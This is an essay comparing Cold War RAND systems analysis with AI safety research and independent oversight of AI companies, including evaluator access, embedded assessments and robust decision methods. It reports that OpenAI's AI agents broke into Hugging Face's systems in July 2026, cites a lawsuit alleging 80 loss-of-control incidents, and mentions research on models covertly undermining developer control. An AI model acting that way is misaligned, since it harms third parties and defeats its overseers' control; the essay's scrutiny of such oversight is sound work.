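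Many AI safety researchers publish first on preprint sites or on LessWrong, an online forum. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and a job in the field is not enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for research on the newest models. Transformer gives no figure for the share of this work that eventually passes peer review. The rest of machine learning also relies heavily on preprints, and its overworked reviewers sometimes use ChatGPT to review papers, so the lack of peer review may do less harm than it would in other sciences.

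Isolation appears to have harmed the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic work. Critics of research on "scheming" by AI models compare it with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. They note that most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon.

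Some insiders share these concerns. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes it had made. Eight said it was too insular, four said its members did not think enough for themselves, and three said it was too close to the leading AI companies.

They also disagreed about AI itself. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story that an AI with the wrong goals would take over, and two rejected it. McLean's sample may exaggerate the disagreement, because he looked for a range of opinions. It may also understate it, because everyone he interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI, whose staff are among the most pessimistic, was available.

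RAND's analysts disagreed with one another and still got the missile gap wrong, so a better test of openness is whether people who reject a community's shared assumptions can examine its evidence. Blackett could not see the secret information that undermined his 1956 calculations. By contrast, titotal could run the AI 2027 model, and Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute published estimates of existential risk, without anyone's permission. On questions that depend on what happens inside AI companies, critics are closer to Blackett's position.

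### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

AI companies know about their unreleased models, and how their staff use them, long before the public does. At the time of Google's Gemini 1.5, the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was having outsiders test models before release. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including records of the models' reasoning. METR then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

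Companies also control what their own researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then allowed a closer look. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI did not pay them. Their report came out about six weeks after the period it covered, whereas thirteen years passed before any newspaper mentioned the SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war.

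The investigation was narrow. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had noticed gaps. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they admitted that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave. METR expects that to take weeks or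 months.

The officers in Omaha could not easily turn away Kistiakowsky, whom the president had sent, but OpenAI could have refused to let Wijk and colleagues in. They told Reuters that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and said the redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, their concern resembles an analyst's fear of losing his clearance, which Belfield describes as a powerful way to induce conformity.

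In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
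| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
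| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The terms come from the assessors' announcements and from two news reports, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

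The assessors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

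Some of the terms are better than they first appear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Officials who attended SIOP briefings had no comparable way to tell the public what they had been unable to check.

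Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). In an essay named after Wilson's *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) warns that AI advisers may have hidden financial interests like those Wilson found among nuclear scientists. Anthropic's tie to Accenture is public, so critics can at least take it into account. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

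Better access would not answer every question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

### Private doubt and public alarm

Leading AI developers have voiced alarm openly, whereas officials during the Vietnam War kept their doubts private and reassured the public. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development of advanced models after researchers left Anthropic and spoke publicly about existential threats. McNamara never made a comparable public statement while in office.

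Public alarm can also serve a company's interests. Transformer argues that executives warn of catastrophe and then present their company as the responsible one that has to build the technology first. If so, an executive's warning may not reveal how dangerous he thinks his company's work is. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

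Some employees may also be keeping quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed his description and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Balesni and Korbak could give the public their side immediately, while Ellsberg's doubts about the nuclear war plan stayed inside the government for years.

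Nobody outside the companies knows whether their internal estimates of risk match the published ones. Historians learned of McNamara's doubts from private records. At OpenAI, similar evidence may be in the Slack messages that the assessors cannot read. California has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The allegations are unproven, but a court can order a company to hand over internal records. If that happens, outsiders may get to compare what OpenAI's managers told one another with what they told the public, as readers of the Pentagon Papers could for Vietnam.

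## Which ways of working corrected such errors?

Access to companies' records would let outsiders find mistakes, but usually only after somebody has acted on them. In the 1950s some RAND analysts instead studied how to choose weapons that would still be useful if the forecasts behind the choice were wrong. Their methods could limit the damage from an error, but correcting it usually took a new observation or an outsider who could check the work.

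### From the best system to an adequate one

RAND's early analysts mostly looked for the system that would do best in one assumed war. By the mid-1950s they were looking for systems that would do tolerably well in many different wars, as Hitch recommended. Kahn later called this change a "technological breakthrough", though he expected some readers to be annoyed that RAND claimed credit for common sense.

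In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) taught the approach to Air Force audiences, using the B-36 bomber as a warning. Wohlstetter (1958) recounts in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* that American planners conceived the B-36 in 1941 to carry 10,000 pounds of high explosive to Germany if Britain fell. After the war, the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, and the bomber might carry atomic bombs, meet jet fighters, and use overseas bases or refuel in the air. The studies that settled its range, speed and altitude had considered none of these changes, any one of which could have made the bomber worthless or far more valuable.

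Each surprise may have looked unlikely in 1941, but some surprise was nearly certain. If 50 independent events each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 92 per cent.

Kahn and Mann advised postponing the choice. An air force that doesn't know whether it will need a fast bomber or a long-range one can develop both designs on paper, and perhaps as far as tooling, for millions of dollars rather than billions. They cited a magazine report that the American intercontinental missile had got its engine this way. The missile programme had lagged because accurate guidance seemed too difficult, until the hydrogen bomb made even inaccurate missiles useful. Engineers could then adapt a rocket booster from an unrelated cruise missile.

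For choices that could not wait, Kahn and Mann worked through an invented example. A country has $150 million to divide among area defences, local defences and shelters for its airfields. The table shows what percentage of its force survives each of three attacks.

| Plan (millions for area defence, local defence, shelters) | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
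| Best for a small attack (72, 25, 53) | 69.5 | 39.1 | 15.8 |
| Best for a medium attack (50, 40, 60) | 68.1 | 39.9 | 19.5 |
| Best for a large attack (0, 0, 150) | 51.3 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Compromise (30, 30, 90) | 66.2 | 38.2 | 23.6 |

The compromise comes within 3.3 points of the best plan for each attack, though it is never the best plan itself. A plan made only for a large attack falls 18 points short if the attack is small.

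To find the compromise, Kahn and Mann marked, for each attack, every division of the money that did at least 95 per cent as well as the best one. Some divisions met this standard for both the small and the medium attack, but none of those met it for the large attack, so Kahn and Mann lowered the standard for the large attack to 90 per cent. They could have lowered it for the smaller attacks instead, and thought nobody was likely to find an objective way to decide. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, likewise considered true optimisation extremely difficult for long-range military decisions. He thought analysts could contribute more by showing which assumptions a result was sensitive to.

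The new method of testing a plan against several assumptions did not prevent RAND's error about the missile gap, because an analyst can test a plan against 200, 400 and 700 Soviet missiles and still leave out the true number.

### Arguing from the other side's assumptions

Analysts can sometimes settle a dispute without agreeing on the facts. In an a fortiori analysis, they make the disputed assumptions favour the rival option and check whether the option they prefer is still better. If it is, people who hold those assumptions should accept it too.

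In Kahn and Mann's example, the country already has $30 million worth of each kind of defence and can spend another $60 million. They recommended spending it on shelters. Their imagined opponents wanted local defences, area defences or a mixture of the two, so they assumed that each opponent's preferred defence was 10 per cent more effective and shelters 10 per cent less effective. Shelters still beat local defences against all three attacks. Compared with the mixture, shelters did about as well against the two lighter attacks and much better against the large one.

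The supporter of area defences had a better case. On his assumptions, 70 per cent of the force would survive a small attack with area defences and 65 per cent with shelters. Against a large attack, shelters would save 21 per cent and area defences less than half as much. Kahn and Mann only needed to persuade him not to rule out a large attack, even if he thought it unlikely. If he still disagreed, they could use a break-even analysis to calculate how effective area defences would have to be to equal shelters, then ask whether he believed they would be that effective.

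The air base study contained an argument of this kind. Ground refuelling was cheaper even without counting bombers lost on the ground, so an officer who doubted the Soviets would attack could still accept the recommendation.

The argument fails if the analyst concedes only some of the disputed assumptions. The safety rule costs $10 billion and is assumed to be certain to prevent a $10 trillion disaster. A sceptic who puts the chance of disaster at 0.25 per cent should accept the rule, because it has an expected saving of $25 billion. But if he also thinks the rule would remove only a quarter of the risk, the expected saving falls to about $6 billion and he should reject it. Kahn and Mann also valued the technique for getting across "extremely unpalatable conclusions", so the audience has good reason to ask which assumptions the analyst did not concede.

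### Robust decision making

In the early 2000s Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND developed robust decision making, a computer-based procedure for deep uncertainty, where analysts cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities of its inputs.

The analysts list some strategies and test each one against hundreds or thousands of possible futures that combine different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions in which a strategy fails. A water plan, for example, might fail mainly when rainfall drops and the population grows quickly. The analysts revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. Officials can see what they would have to believe about the future to prefer one strategy to another, although the analysts do not predict which future will happen.

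Changing many assumptions together matters because errors can combine, as the mishaps did in Bunn and Tsipis's missile calculation.

Analysts often compare the results by regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The next table is an invented example with three AI policies and three futures. It shows payoffs in arbitrary units, with regrets in brackets.

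| Policy | AI progress is slow | Progress is fast and AI is easy to control | Progress is fast and AI is hard to control | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 60 (0) | 100 (0) | −100 (140) | 140 |
| Proceed in stages, with safety tests | 50 (10) | 70 (30) | 20 (20) | 30 |
| Impose strict limits | 20 (40) | 10 (90) | 40 (0) | 90 |

Suppose an adviser gives the three futures probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The expected values of the policies are then 60, 55 and 18, so he recommends acceleration. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would not need probabilities and would proceed in stages.

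Ignoring probabilities completely is also a mistake, because the official would then make the same choice even if the chance of uncontrollable AI were one in a billion. Wohlstetter saw no use in a criterion that required exact probabilities for the defection of England, Libya, Canada or Texas, since nobody knew them. But he thought analysts could look for systems that made the choice depend only on large differences in likelihood. In the example, if the chance of slow progress stays at 50 per cent, proceeding in stages has the higher expected value whenever the chance of fast progress with uncontrollable AI is above about 13 per cent. The official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that level, which is easy if she thinks it is 1 per cent or 50, but not if she thinks it is near 13.

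The answer also depends on which futures the analyst includes. An analyst might add one in which a rival country is about to take a decisive lead, with payoffs of 50 for acceleration, −100 for stages and −120 for strict limits. The largest regrets would then be 140 for acceleration, 150 for stages and 170 for strict limits, so the regret rule would now favour acceleration. An analyst could therefore get the result they wanted by including this future or leaving it out.

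In robust decision making, analysts treat such a result as a reason to redesign the policy. Suppose the government still proceeds in stages but loosens the rules if it learns that a rival is close to a decisive lead. If this change lowers the payoff by 5 units in each of the original futures and raises it from −100 to −20 in the new one, the policy's largest regret is 70, half that of acceleration. The improvement depends on detecting the rival's progress in time, and critics of MAIM doubt that intelligence agencies can do so.

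### How well did other remedies work?

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, starts from an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and ask which could fail while it is in use. They choose signs that would warn of a failure, steps that would make it less likely and preparations in case it happens. Westmoreland's strategy of attrition, for example, assumed that the enemy would keep accepting battle, so a useful warning sign would have been who started the fights. Enthoven's office collected that evidence, but the strategy did not change in response.

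It is hard to prove that such planning improves results, because nobody sees how the same plan would have done without it. The air base study offers some support, since it stated that its figures depended on warning, and RAND later proposed ways to improve that warning.

Competing teams have a mixed record. The Army and Navy estimated Soviet missile numbers more accurately than the Air Force, but officials could not tell this until they had satellite photographs. Team B introduced new errors. A second team can show officials that the evidence allows more than one answer, but officials need new evidence to choose between them.

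Net assessment compares two countries' forces together with their doctrines, organisations and habits, and aims to diagnose the competition rather than recommend a weapon. Andrew Marshall, who had worked on uncertainty at RAND in the 1950s, led this work at the Pentagon for four decades. Net assessment deals directly with mirror imaging, because analysts have to ask how the other side would judge the balance. Hines's interviews with Soviet officers, which Marshall sponsored, came too late to correct American analysts during the Cold War. Many net assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot compare their judgements with what happened.

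The SIGMA war games gave officials a good warning about North Vietnam's endurance, but the administration bombed anyway. One success is also weak evidence of how often games mislead. Wohlstetter complained that players concentrate on exploiting the rules, even though the rules are often in doubt. Fisher (1967), in *Some Comments on Systems Analysis*, called gaming "time-consuming, expensive, and unreliable". Wohlstetter described a simpler exercise in which RAND's analysts tried one defensive tactic on a map, worked out the enemy's best reply, and then tried another tactic. This can expose a weak defence, but like a game it cannot establish what the enemy will do.

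Scored forecasts have better experimental support. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to short training in probability and some to teams. Both made the forecasts more accurate. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so the result applies more directly to forecasts of next year's AI benchmarks than to forecasts of extinction risk by 2100. Scoring has also shown that some AI forecasts were too cautious.

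Independent replication works well when the original analysts publish enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. After titotal checked the AI 2027 code, one of the forecasters released a new version of the model. But in the Safeguard dispute, Davis had to reconstruct the experts' calculations four years after the vote. Majone and Quade (1980), in *Beware the Pitfalls*, warned that poor documentation can make a large model almost impossible for outsiders to reproduce, while complete documentation may be too long for even an expert to digest. Replication also doesn't correct errors in shared inputs. A second team could have correctly repeated every RAND calculation of the late 1950s and still used the wrong number of Soviet missiles.

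### No-regret steps and resilience for AI

Some recent advice on AI follows Kahn's preference for adequate systems. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six broad strategies the United States might follow, and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. A no-regret step would be worth taking in every future under consideration. None of the three policies in the illustrative table qualifies, since each has some regret in at least one future. Governments are more likely to find such steps among small, cheap measures than among complete strategies.

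In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country competing in AI should try to maximise its net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are a normal part of operating complex technological systems. A country that handles accidents well could therefore overtake the one that first builds the most advanced systems. Suppose the leader's economy gains 10 per cent a year from AI and loses 4 per cent to accidents, while a more careful rival gains 9 per cent and loses 2 per cent. If they start level, the rival is about 10 per cent ahead after ten years.

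Jackson explores how different accident costs would affect net benefits in four intermediate scenarios. The argument is weaker in extreme cases, because a small yearly advantage would not have time to accumulate if one country quickly gained a decisive military lead, or if a single accident was so bad that nobody recovered. Resilience may still be worth building for the less extreme cases, but it would not be enough for people who accept Carlsmith's premises.

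A full robust decision making study of AI policy would have to run far more than four scenarios and model how each policy affects progress, accidents and rival governments. Analysts disagree about all three, so they would have to run several models and report where the results differ. The study could still be useful if one policy did badly in nearly all the models.

### What robust choices cost

Preparing for many futures costs money that is wasted in most of them. Kahn and Mann accepted this, comparing unused development projects to fire insurance for a house that never burns down. They estimated that the United States had invested $50 billion to $100 billion in its bomber force, and thought that spending even a few billion more would be sensible if it made the force 10 per cent more effective. On those figures, the improvement would be worth roughly $5 billion to $10 billion, but only if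 the country needed a more effective force. McNamara later concluded that it already had more nuclear power than it required.

A plan can also look robust because the analyst has measured the wrong thing. Wohlstetter imagined an air force that took its bombers apart and buried the pieces under concrete in the Antarctic. The bombers would survive any attack, but they could not retaliate. Similarly, an AI policy that prevented anyone from using AI would look good if the analyst counted only accidents.

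Compromise also weakens a policy that works only if people believe it will last. Kahn and Wiener, in *Ways To Go Wrong*, defended keeping options open but admitted that "sometimes almost any policy pursued firmly is better than no policy". A company will not spend heavily to meet a safety standard that it expects the government to drop next year, and a rival will not trust a promise of restraint that contains too many exceptions.

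Kahn and Wiener also accepted that for some problems no reasonable design works in all the likely conditions. AI policy may be one of these problems. If a government would lose its independence by slowing AI development in one future, but lose control of its AI systems by not slowing it in another, a compromise could fail in both. Officials would then gain more from finding out which future they were in than from refining the compromise.
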